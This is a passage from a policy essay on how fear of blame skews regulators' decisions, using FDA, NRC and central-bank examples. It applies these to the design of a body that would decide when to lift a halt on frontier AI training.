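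The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, which is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Safety research must therefore halve the danger nearly six times (2⁵·⁸ is about 57). Gan bases a central estimate of the research's productivity on the forecasters' guess that a cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. At that productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety. The total is 17.2 months, which fits into 30 months. But if the research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as the estimate, no rule can fulfil both promises.

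Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the estimate. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so repeating the original development path takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on more safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. It is not known whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

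Gan calls the inputs judgments rather than estimates, so the figures 0.57 and 0.69 mean little outside the example, but the reasoning applies more widely. A tight ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and if research might produce it arbitrarily slowly, no one can safely promise a deadline. The plan of learning first also depends on early lessons still applying to stronger models. If half of that knowledge didn't carry over, research would have to be more productive than the central estimate for the plan to work.

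Slowing down can also backfire in the model, because existing AI systems stay in use during a delay and a dangerous one has more chances to do harm. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the slower schedules Gan tests would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A regulator that misses a deadline may be afraid of blame, or may have found that safety research is going badly, and outsiders can't tell which from the delay alone. Forcing the regulator to approve on time would correct the bias in the first case, but in the second it would let training resume when the danger was greatest.

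### Aiming at the right bar

The number of approvals is a poor measure of whether a reform has worked. If the FDA doubled its accepted false-approval rate to 5 per cent for every disease, it would approve more drugs. On Isakov and colleagues' figures, this would move it closer to the best rate for pancreatic cancer but further from the best rate for prostate cancer. A correction for blame should make officials weigh wrong approvals and wrong refusals accurately, which will sometimes mean refusing more often.

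Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and others could estimate the harm from each kind of error, while FDA officials kept the final decision. A similar board for a halt on AI training would need to estimate the harm from resuming too early, the harm from each further year of waiting, and how fast research was reducing the danger. It would also need to be told how much weight to give future generations, which can matter more than any of the evidence, as the table of bars shows.

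The rate of research progress limits the reasons officials can give for refusing to lift the halt. If research has stopped reducing the danger or revealing anything new about it, they can no longer say they are waiting for evidence. They might still be right to refuse, but they would have to argue that the risk is too high to accept at all.

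## Deadlines, defaults and expiry dates

Officials can keep delaying a decision even when there is no more evidence to wait for. To prevent this, legislators have set deadlines for deciding, default outcomes that apply if officials don't decide in time, and expiry dates that end a ban unless somebody renews it. If a deadline has no default, the ban stays in place when officials miss it, which they often do. Sylvester (2024) reports that US federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total.

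### When silence means permission

Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it, and Seidman notes that the law limited the grounds for rejection. The 1962 amendments reversed this default and, by the FDA's own account, required the agency to approve an application before it took effect.

The change affected which act could get an official into trouble. Before 1962 an official had to act to keep a drug off the market, and the company knew whom to complain about. If the official did nothing, the drug went on sale, and if it later hurt people the official could say that the FDA had never endorsed it. After 1962 doing nothing kept the drug off the market, and every approval could be traced to a named official. If people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, as the vaccine experiments suggest, the change made refusing a drug safer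 for officials than letting it through, which had been the safer choice before.

Thalidomide shows the danger of the old default. Frances Kelsey had 60 days to object, and she kept the drug off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Seidman thinks no system should count on such dedication. He concludes from the episode that the procedure gave officials too little chance to study the evidence or resist pressure from companies. Kelsey's method also shows that a default is weaker than it looks if officials decide when an application is complete. She used that power well, but an official who only feared blame could restart the clock in the same way.

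The FDA still treats silence as permission to start testing a drug on people. A company may begin 30 days after the agency receives its application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA holds up only a small minority of first applications, so most companies can start without a signed approval. The risk is tolerable because early trials are small and the agency can stop them at any time.

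Once the FDA has imposed a hold, the default reverses, and the trial stays stopped until the agency says it may go ahead, even if its answer is late. That seems sensible, since by then somebody has identified a particular problem. A halt on AI training would start with the same default.

### The review clock

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the FDA charge companies fees, also set deadlines for its reviews. The agency had six months to review priority drugs, which either treat conditions with no satisfactory alternative or improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months to review the others. Congress cut the second deadline to 10 months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten.

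Missing that target put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. But Daniel Carpenter says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that the main penalty for missing any single deadline is criticism, because investors, analysts and patient groups watch the date.

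A review deadline works partly by changing what people can blame officials for, because it sets a day on which a slow review becomes a failure. In the threshold formula, *d*, the official's share of the loss from a delay error, rises as the deadline approaches, even though nobody has identified a patient harmed by the delay. After the deadline, *d* falls again because a late drug can no longer count towards the target.

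Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for this pattern in 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the agency approved drugs still awaiting approval. For priority drugs under the new law, the rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak.

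Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12 under the original law. When Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months, approvals in month 10 rose sharply, though the difference between month 10 and the months just after it could have been chance. The deadline very probably caused the bunching, because it is hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would have changed in step with it.

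Carpenter and colleagues then asked whether the FDA had made worse decisions under pressure. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, they compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the rest. The drugs approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious warning a drug label can carry, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. If 5 per cent of the other drugs got a black-box warning, about 15 per cent of those approved near a deadline would have got one. Drugs approved near a deadline also had more safety alerts. Companies more often stopped selling some form of them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

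These comparisons allowed for the disease, the year, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority and how many drugs already treated that disease. The late approvals may still have been harder cases in some way the data did not record.

The suspected cause is that deadlines leave too little time for the last steps of a review, when officials finish writing the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to complete labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency was less likely to convene an advisory committee for drugs under a deadline. If this explanation is right, some of the harm came from poor instructions for good drugs, and a larger staff could have prevented it without removing the deadlines. Carpenter recommended more money for staff.

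### How firm the evidence is

The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of the findings, which Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to seven times more likely to get black-box warnings. The agency replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

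Carpenter then admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, and said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. In his corrected figures, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change the comparison a good deal.

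The two sides also disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, Woodcock's deputy, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter had counted only 88 of 314 drugs in that group. If Throckmorton was right, the drugs approved at other times were a small and possibly unusual comparison group.

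Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in the data of the larger 2011 study as well, and thought it had left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, the same three and two colleagues (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs in the FDA's internal database and again found no link between safety problems and the timing of approval. They were FDA officials, as Mezher (2017) points out in *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval*, so they were judging their own agency's work.

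Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, did find a link between deadlines and later safety problems. Among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such problems. These included official safety communications, which are milder and much more common than withdrawals. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be dangerous. The quickest reviews were probably the easiest ones.

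On balance, approvals near a deadline seem somewhat riskier, but the figure of 6.92 deserves little weight because only 11 of the 219 drugs in the FDA's database were withdrawn.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner, and the estimates of life-years gained after 1992 support this. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. This is somewhat reassuring about the system as a whole, though Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who led the agency's reply to Carpenter, co-wrote the paper.

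Regulators also rush when no law requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that nearly 19 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths.

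This counts against the view that fear of blame always makes regulators slow. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people judge an agency by how many drugs it approves, which they can see immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. They estimate that the rushes cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients the drugs had helped. They write that if regulators are generally too strict, rushing could even leave the public better off.

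They also point out that it would be a strange way to correct the strictness, because it relaxes the standard only for drugs that happen to be waiting when the year ends. A statutory clock has a similar fault, because it puts the most pressure on reviews that are unfinished when time runs out, and those may be the ones with the most serious doubts.

### Refusing on time

A regulator can meet a review deadline by refusing an application. Carpenter and colleagues note that rejecting a drug just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. They excluded unapproved drugs, partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them, so their study does not show how many refusals the deadlines caused.

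A body that decides whether to resume training could therefore meet every deadline by refusing. The FDA's deadlines probably led to so many approvals because a company, and often patients, backed each application. Each FDA deadline also runs from the day the company submits its application. There is no application for "broad scientific consensus", so a deadline for ending a halt would have to run from a calendar date or from a request by a developer or a government.

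If the body missed its deadline, the usual remedies would be slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* says members of Congress can write letters to a late agency, hold hearings, or offer funding and threaten to withhold it. Someone could also sue, but courts tend to respond by setting a new deadline. Open Casebook, a site of teaching materials for law students, calls that hardly a sufficient remedy when the agency has already missed one.

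### Bans that expire every year

A ban with an expiry date ends if officials do nothing, but in practice somebody usually renews it. Since December 2015, for example, the annual law that funds the FDA has included a clause that stops the agency from considering trials of gene-edited human embryos. The clause lapses with the funding, and Congress has put it back each time.

Its wording shows how a ban can override a default. The FDA may not acknowledge an application for such a trial, and the law treats the application as never received. Without that second provision, a trial might have become lawful after 30 days because the FDA had not responded.

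Renewal is easy because the clause is a few lines in a spending bill that Congress has to pass to keep the government running. Opponents of the clause won't vote down the whole bill over it, and supporters never have to defend it separately. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, and the full committee restored it within weeks. Although the ban legally expires unless Congress renews it, in practice ending it requires somebody willing to take responsibility for deleting it. Since 1996, Congress has used the same method to renew a ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

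Some annual bans do end. Congress renewed a ban on new oil and gas leases off much of the American coast each year for more than 25 years, then let it lapse in 2008, a few months after petrol passed four dollars a gallon. Drivers could see the price they were paying, whether or not offshore drilling would have lowered it much. Embryo editing, by contrast, might benefit only a few people, and most of them can already avoid passing on a disease by having embryos tested.

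The effort required for renewal also matters. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons was due to expire after ten years unless Congress passed a new law. Congress did not, and the ban ended in September 2004. By contrast, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years, agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. The reactors covered by Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium also stayed offline after it ran out.

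### Ends unless renewed, or continues unless lifted

For a halt on AI training, the choice of default would decide who has to act and therefore who is exposed to blame.

| Rule for the halt | If nobody acts | Who is most exposed to blame |
|---|---|---|
| It continues until the body lifts it | Training stays stopped | Members who vote to lift it, if something then goes wrong |
| It ends on a set date unless the body renews it | Training resumes | Members who vote to renew it, each time they do; after a disaster, those who let it lapse |
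| It continues, but the body must publish a reasoned decision by a set date | Training stays stopped, and the body is visibly late | Members who lift it, and members who refuse for reasons that others can show to be weak |

The official in the earlier example felt 0.9 of the loss from a wrong approval and 0.05 of the loss from a wrong refusal, and required odds of safety of 180 to 1. Now suppose that the halt ends unless renewed, and that the public blames the official half as much for a disaster after a lapse and twice as much for a delay after a vote to renew. The official's shares of the two losses become 0.45 and 0.1, and the required odds fall to 45 to 1.

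That is still stricter than the 10 to 1 that would be best for society, but it could matter a great deal. In the earlier example of tests that miss some dangers entirely, the odds of safety could never exceed 50 to 1. An official who required 180 to 1 would refuse forever, while one who required 45 to 1 would agree after nine successful tests. (These shares are invented, and nobody has measured how much a default changes blame.)

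The effect could easily be smaller. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress attacked the FAA for doing too little, so inaction is a poor defence when people expected an official to act. If resumed training led to a catastrophe, the public would probably treat a vote not to renew the halt much like a vote to permit training. Members who foresaw this would renew the halt every year, and it would continue as if it had no expiry date.

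Voting rules might matter more than psychology. Suppose a body of nine members needs six votes to act and splits five to four. Neither side has enough votes, so the default applies whichever side has the majority. The halt continues if a vote is needed to lift it, and ends if a vote is needed to renew it.

If the United States and China each had a veto, either could keep the halt going alone under the first rule, or end it alone under the second. Under the second rule, a government that wanted to resume training could vote against renewal without having to cheat or openly leave the treaty.

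An expiry date would also affect how developers use the halt. They would have a reason to pay for safety research if they had to persuade somebody to lift it, but if they only had to wait, they could spend the time buying chips and preparing large training runs to start the morning it expired.

### A clock on a decision that nobody can reverse

Whether a deadline is worth having depends on how much harm a rushed mistake would do. Suppose a deadline prevents a year of delay, which would have done 1 unit of harm to society, but raises the chance of a harmful approval from 1 to 3 per cent. If officials can withdraw the product and so limit the damage to 20 units, rushing adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units, which is less than the harm from the delay. If they can't, and the damage is 1,000 units, rushing adds an expected loss of 20 units, and the deadline does more harm than good.

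Most of the evidence on review clocks comes from cases like the first. Carpenter and Downing measured mistakes by warnings, alerts and withdrawals, which the FDA used afterwards to limit the harm. If thieves copied a dangerous AI model, a regulator might have no similar way to limit the harm. When a mistake could be permanent, it would be hard to defend a clock that made resumption automatic, or a penalty only for approving late, unless waiting was itself very dangerous, for instance because a secret project was close to success.

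A deadline to publish a reasoned decision, with no automatic lifting, avoids most of this danger. The FDA's rule for clinical holds already works this way: the agency must explain itself on time, but the trial stays stopped meanwhile. A resumption body could be required to state each year which conditions developers had not met, what evidence would meet them and whether research was still reducing the danger from AI. Each refusal would then be dated and signed, and outsiders could see if the body gave the same reason three years running while the evidence changed.

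The body could still publish empty reports, or none. A penalty for lateness might help, but it would need to be moderate. Harvard Magazine describes a mathematical model by Carpenter and Justin Grimmer in which doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could increase errors fourfold or more. The risk of error is smaller when the deadline applies to a report rather than a permission, because the next report can correct a hurried refusal.

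Haste could still do serious harm if the body used its report to announce that training could resume. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs that regulators approve during busy periods, with a second review before the final go-ahead. A resumption body could do the same with any decision to lift the halt. The second review would take some months and give members who feared blame another chance to say no. But it would also prevent a deadline from restarting training by itself.

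## Making officials answer for the costs of delay

A duty to explain each refusal does little if officials only have to describe the dangers of saying yes. They could describe those dangers accurately every year and never mention what was lost by waiting. Legislators and presidents have tried to correct this by changing what officials must weigh or who must answer for the result.

### A duty to count lost benefits

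The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, used to describe its job as providing "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. By that description, the agency has not failed when a useful reactor goes unbuilt. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. An NRC paper quotes the Act as requiring that licensing not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the commissioners approved a new statement that refers to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* prints both versions.

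Changing a mission statement doesn't create a penalty for officials who delay. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the commission while it was choosing the new wording, pointed out that Congress had left the agency's independence and authority unchanged (Hanson, in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*). In the threshold formula, Congress had told officials to include *D*, the loss from a delay error, but had not changed *d*, the share of that loss they would feel themselves.

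President Trump added the pressure in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), in the Federal Register. He accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs of "such risk aversion". He ordered it to consider safety alongside what more nuclear power would do for the economy and national security. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a long review could bring in more money. The order requires the agency to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and caps its fees, so it must pay for any extra hours itself. The NRC put fixed caps into its fee rule for 2026, according to GAO (2026), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

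### Nuclear licensing since the change

In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, its first such approval for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade (NRC 2026). The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. By November the NRC had also given Long Mott Energy a permit for four small reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas, again ahead of schedule.

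The new mandate may not deserve much of the credit. TerraPower applied four months before the ADVANCE Act became law and more than a year before Trump's order. The NRC issued the permit in March but didn't finish the first major change to its reactor rules under that order until October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), so the new rules can't explain the permit. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that TerraPower's design was the seventh advanced design the agency had reviewed in recent years, and that it finished all seven reviews on time or early. Judi Greenwald, who runs a nuclear think tank, says in Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026) that the White House hadn't realised the agency was already speeding up. Software also helped, according to the NRC's chief data officer, cited in Graham's *Artificial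 intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026).

Some of the reforms slowed the agency down. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and in February 2026 it was still holding a rule on fusion reactors that the commissioners had been ready to publish the previous May. The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*.

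It is too early to tell whether the faster approvals were good ones. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the Long Mott permit "reckless" (Lyman (2026), in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*). Nobody has built these reactors yet, so no operating record exists to test his judgment. The speed of a review is known as soon as it ends, but a mistake about a reactor may take decades to appear.

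A government could easily give a resumption body the same duty, to consider what more capable AI would do for medicine or the economy. If nobody enforced it, the members could comply by writing a paragraph saying they had considered the benefits and found the risks greater. If a president enforced it, the outcome would depend largely on what that president wanted.

### Publishing the cost of waiting

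A stricter duty would require the body to quantify the harm from delay. Government scientists did this during the pause on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and the advisers had the estimate when they voted to resume its use.

A body deciding whether to extend a halt on AI training should compare the harm another year of delay would do with the risk it would remove. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a year of safety research would cut its probability from 12 to 8 per cent. The year would then prevent 4 units of expected harm. The body should wait if the delay would do 1 unit of harm, but if it would do 6, resuming now would do less harm than resuming in a year.

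A regulator that estimates the harm from its own delays has an obvious reason to keep the figure low or leave it out. At the 1973 hearings on Peltzman's work, the FDA said the benefits of its system "far outweigh any risks", but Seidman notes that it didn't try to measure either.

One remedy is to appoint someone to speak for the people who lose by the delay. The FDA has had patient representatives on some of its advisory committees since the 1990s. Congress went further for small businesses in 1976, when it created an Office of Advocacy to argue for them inside the government. But in 2010 that office published a study by the economists Nicole and Mark Crain that put the cost of federal regulation at $1.75 trillion a year, and the Congressional Research Service, among others, questioned their methods. An advocate for resuming AI training would face the same temptation to exaggerate, and would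 have much less data to check its estimates against.

The form of an estimate also affects whether regulators take it seriously. A senior FDA official told Seidman that economic analysis was "kind of ridiculous", but called Wardell's work "important". Unlike Peltzman, Wardell had named particular drugs and discussed the medical evidence, which was how the FDA's own staff thought. AI safety specialists might likewise dismiss a forecast of lost economic growth but take seriously the example of a particular medical system that a laboratory had designed and could not train. Politicians may not base their positions on either kind of evidence. Seidman quotes a congressman who said that once you have a position, "you use the scientists' testimony as ammunition".

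### Sharing the decision

An official who fears being blamed alone can share the responsibility with others. By the 1970s the FDA relied on a growing number of outside advisory committees. One official explained that the responsibility was "too heavy for a government agency to bear alone" and that outside advice was a means of "broadening responsibility". Seidman takes the remark from a book published in 1971.

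Sharing blame doesn't necessarily lower the bar. If a committee takes half the blame for wrong approvals and half for wrong refusals, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the bar of an official who cares only about blame. Sharing does lower the bar of an official who also cares about the real losses, because blame then counts for less relative to those losses. In the earlier example, an official who gave a weight of 0.2 to both kinds of loss required odds of 44 to 1. Halving the blame lowers this to about 29 to 1, still well above society's 10 to 1.

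A committee can do more than this if it protects officials from blame more when they approve than when they refuse, but that depends on how it votes. The panel that backed the melanoma drug RP1 made it easier to approve, but a panel that votes no makes refusal even safer for officials. The votes also aren't binding. The FDA turned down Inamed's implants after its advisers had supported them, and approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had overwhelmingly opposed it.

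Every extra committee can also say no. If two panels must both approve a sound case, and each would independently do so 80 per cent of the time, the case gets through only 64 per cent of the time. Trump evidently saw the NRC's outside committee on reactor safety as such an obstacle. He ordered the agency to shrink it to the legal minimum, and in November 2026 the NRC confined its reviews mainly to new or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A similar limit would remove few reviews from a decision on whether to resume frontier training, because almost every question would be new.

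The FDA tried another way of sharing decisions in 2025. Commissioner Makary introduced "priority vouchers" for drugs that served "national interests", promising approval in as little as one month. Ordinary reviews took six to ten months. The head of a drug office usually approves a drug after consulting the reviewers who studied it. For voucher drugs, a committee of senior officials under Prasad voted, and the reviewers had no vote, according to the Associated Press (2026).

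A vote had spread the decision among several people, but one person still had to sign the approval. George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined because he doubted the programme was legal. Sara Brenner, the agency's second-in-command, looked into the law and also declined. The job went to a deputy of Prasad's.

The programme also moved decisions towards people who were more likely to hear complaints about delay, since the White House was giving vouchers to companies that agreed to cut their prices. Some reviewers said they felt the pressure. One person involved told the Associated Press that when reviewers raised gaps in the application for Eli Lilly's obesity pill, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA still delayed two other voucher drugs, partly over safety, after a patient taking one of them had died, so the new arrangement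 hadn't removed all caution. A resumption body designed this way would take the vote from the members who had read the evidence and give it to those closest to the government.

### Experts estimate, politicians decide

In a cleaner division of labor, the experts would state the probability that resuming is safe, and elected officials would decide how high it must be to lift the halt. That decision depends on whose lives count and how much, and AI experts have no special authority on that question.

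Experts might still understate the chance of safety, because if they reported 95 per cent and a disaster followed, few people would remember the other 5 per cent. With society's bar at 0.909, experts who believed the figure was 0.95 but reported 0.90 would prevent resumption, and the politicians would never know that the bias had moved into the estimate. Collecting each expert's figure anonymously and publishing the spread might reduce this bias.

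Politicians have their own reasons for delay. Germany's technical advisers found its reactors fairly robust, and the government closed them anyway. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish the fusion rule, but it got stuck at the White House, under a system in which the president settles any disagreement. Elected officials do at least hear from everyone who loses from a halt, and voters can remove them. It is doubtful that this makes them better judges of a small risk of catastrophe.

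### Choosing or paying members to offset the bias

Economists have worked on a similar problem in central banks. A surprise rise in inflation can briefly increase employment, so a central bank that wants more jobs is tempted to allow inflation to rise. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs, even though everyone has behaved sensibly.

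Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. That dislike offsets the temptation to inflate, but it also leads the banker to do too little for employment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff's ideal banker is therefore stricter than the public but still gives some weight to employment. In 1995 Carl Walsh showed that a contract could do better, at least in a simple model. If the banker loses the right fixed amount for every extra point of inflation, the temptation disappears and the banker still responds properly to shocks.

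Applying Rogoff's method to a resumption body means appointing people who mind delay more than the public does. The official in the running example feels a loss of 90 units from an approval error and 0.5 from a delay error. Suppose a member also gives a weight of 0.85 to the loss of 10 that the delay itself causes. A delay error then counts for 0.5 + 8.5 = 9, and the member requires odds of 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, the same as society's.

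Walsh's method means a penalty. Nobody can charge officials for each delay error, because most of these stay hidden, but refusals are public. Suppose the official loses a fixed amount *t* for every refusal, right or wrong. The official will permit training when

(1 − *p*) × 90 < *p* × 0.5 + *t*

At society's bar, where *p* is 10/11, the left side is 8.18 and *p* × 0.5 is 0.45, so a penalty of 7.73 makes the two sides equal.

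| Penalty for each refusal | Bar the official applies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| 3.86 | 0.952 |
| 7.73 | 0.909 |
| 15.45 | 0.824 |

A penalty twice the right size would make the official too lax, so whoever sets it has to know how large the bias is. Nobody has measured it, and the blame figures used here are still invented. The penalty also has to be reset when the stakes change. If delay became twice as harmful and the penalty stayed the same, society's bar would fall to 0.83 but the official's would fall only to 0.90. The member who minds delay would adjust correctly without a new penalty.

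A 1989 New Zealand law came close to Walsh's contract by letting the government dismiss the governor of its central bank for missing an agreed inflation target. Inflation fell, though it was falling in many other rich countries too. When inflation went slightly over the target in the mid-1990s, the governor kept his job. The NRC's fee caps also penalize slowness, but the penalty falls on the agency's budget, not on the person deciding. Congress also let the NRC pay performance bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 to 18 people, according to GAO. That is too few people to show whether bonuses change how officials treat delay.

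Both methods could go wrong in a resumption body. Appointments matter, as Prasad's refusals at the FDA suggest, but politicians are likely to choose members who agree with them, regardless of how large the bias is. With a penalty for delay, the public would learn after any disaster that the members had an incentive to approve. That would add to the blame for approving, which the penalty was meant to offset.

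### Protection from lawsuits

Protecting officials from lawsuits is not enough to remove their fear of blame. FDA reviewers are already immune from liability for negligence, as Tabarrok and Klein point out, yet they are the officials whose timidity the critics describe. Schmidt talked about congressional hearings and Miller about ruined careers, and immunity doesn't protect reviewers from either.

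Protecting officials from damages may not settle every legal worry. Officials who approve a dangerous drug can still face investigations or lawsuits, the Associated Press reports. Even if they don't have to pay damages, they may still have to give evidence. There was also a question of whether Tidmarsh and Brenner had the authority to sign at all. A law that protects good-faith decisions might not cover a decision the official had no power to make. A resumption body would therefore need explicit power to lift the halt, so that its members could be sure of their authority.

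Court deference to regulators can also favour refusal. Tabarrok and Klein quote Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked for the government and in private practice. He said in 1970 that once the FDA called a product dangerous, not one judge in a hundred would rule against the agency. If courts defer in the same way to a regulator's warnings about AI training, a developer will have little hope of overturning a refusal.

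Job security might do more, because it protects officials from some of the consequences of bad publicity. Miller thought it had failed at the FDA, where civil servants had lifetime tenure but still made decisions defensively. Leaver's findings on electricity commissioners are slightly more hopeful, since those with longer terms were more willing to make decisions that might expose them. But a term protects an official only if the government respects it. Trump fired Hanson from the NRC in June 2025, and Hanson called the dismissal illegal.

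Immunity is still worth having. Without it, a member who voted to resume training could face claims from millions of people, and few sensible candidates would take the job.

### When the correction goes too far

All these designs could produce careless approvals, and critics of the NRC think this has begun. Three serving officials told Camacho that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, wrote to the NRC's chairman about the 47 regulations the agency was revising. They questioned whether it had adequately assessed the revisions' combined effect on safety, and asked what would make it restore a rule it had removed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

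Some of the changes put much more at risk than others. A new rule speeds up public hearings without changing the standards for a licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC has also proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which would change the standard. All five commissioners told a House subcommittee that the agency's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*.

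It can be very hard to tell a correction from an overcorrection. A 700-page report in 1977 described how the FDA's managers had sidelined adversarial reviewers. Seidman says it made "exquisitely clear" that policy had changed, but not whether the change was good.

AI poses a worse problem, because officials face no blame for some of the danger. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent chance of a limited disaster and a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the official refused only for fear of the limited disaster. Expected blame was 0.9 for permitting training and about 0.49 for refusing. Adding the penalty of 7.73 for each refusal raises the second figure to about 8.2, so the official permits training, at an expected loss to society of more than 20,000. The member chosen for minding delay would do the same.

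Each correction was the right size for ordinary disasters, but it removed the caution that happened to protect everyone from extinction. A published estimate is safer in this respect, provided it covers the losses from both resuming and waiting. In this example, it would show a loss of about 20,000 from resuming and about 10 from waiting, and a member who wanted to approve would have to explain why.

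## Lifting in stages and fixing the tests in advance

The published estimate in that example compares ending the halt completely with keeping it in full. A resumption body could also permit a small amount of training, watch what happens and then decide whether to permit more.

In the running example, society should require 10 to 1 odds of safety before ending the halt, and the official who fears blame requires 180 to 1. Suppose the body instead grants a limited permission that it can revoke, which would do 10 units of harm if it proved a mistake, instead of 100. It would also do less good, so wrongly refusing it would lose 5 units of benefit instead of 10. Society should then require odds of 2 to 1, while the same official would require 36 to 1.

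The official is as biased as before, but the tests may be able to show odds of 36 to 1. If the tests can never show odds better than 50 to 1, as in the earlier example, the official would never end the halt outright but would grant the limited permission after seven successful tests.

This works only because the harm shrinks more than the benefit does. If the limited permission were a tenth as dangerous and a tenth as useful, the required odds would stay at 180 to 1. But even then a small step might be worth taking for what officials could learn from it, since a full halt prevents anyone from building the systems whose behaviour they want to see.

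### Approval on a proxy

Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs in two steps, under a procedure called accelerated approval that grew out of the AIDS crisis. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or never happens.

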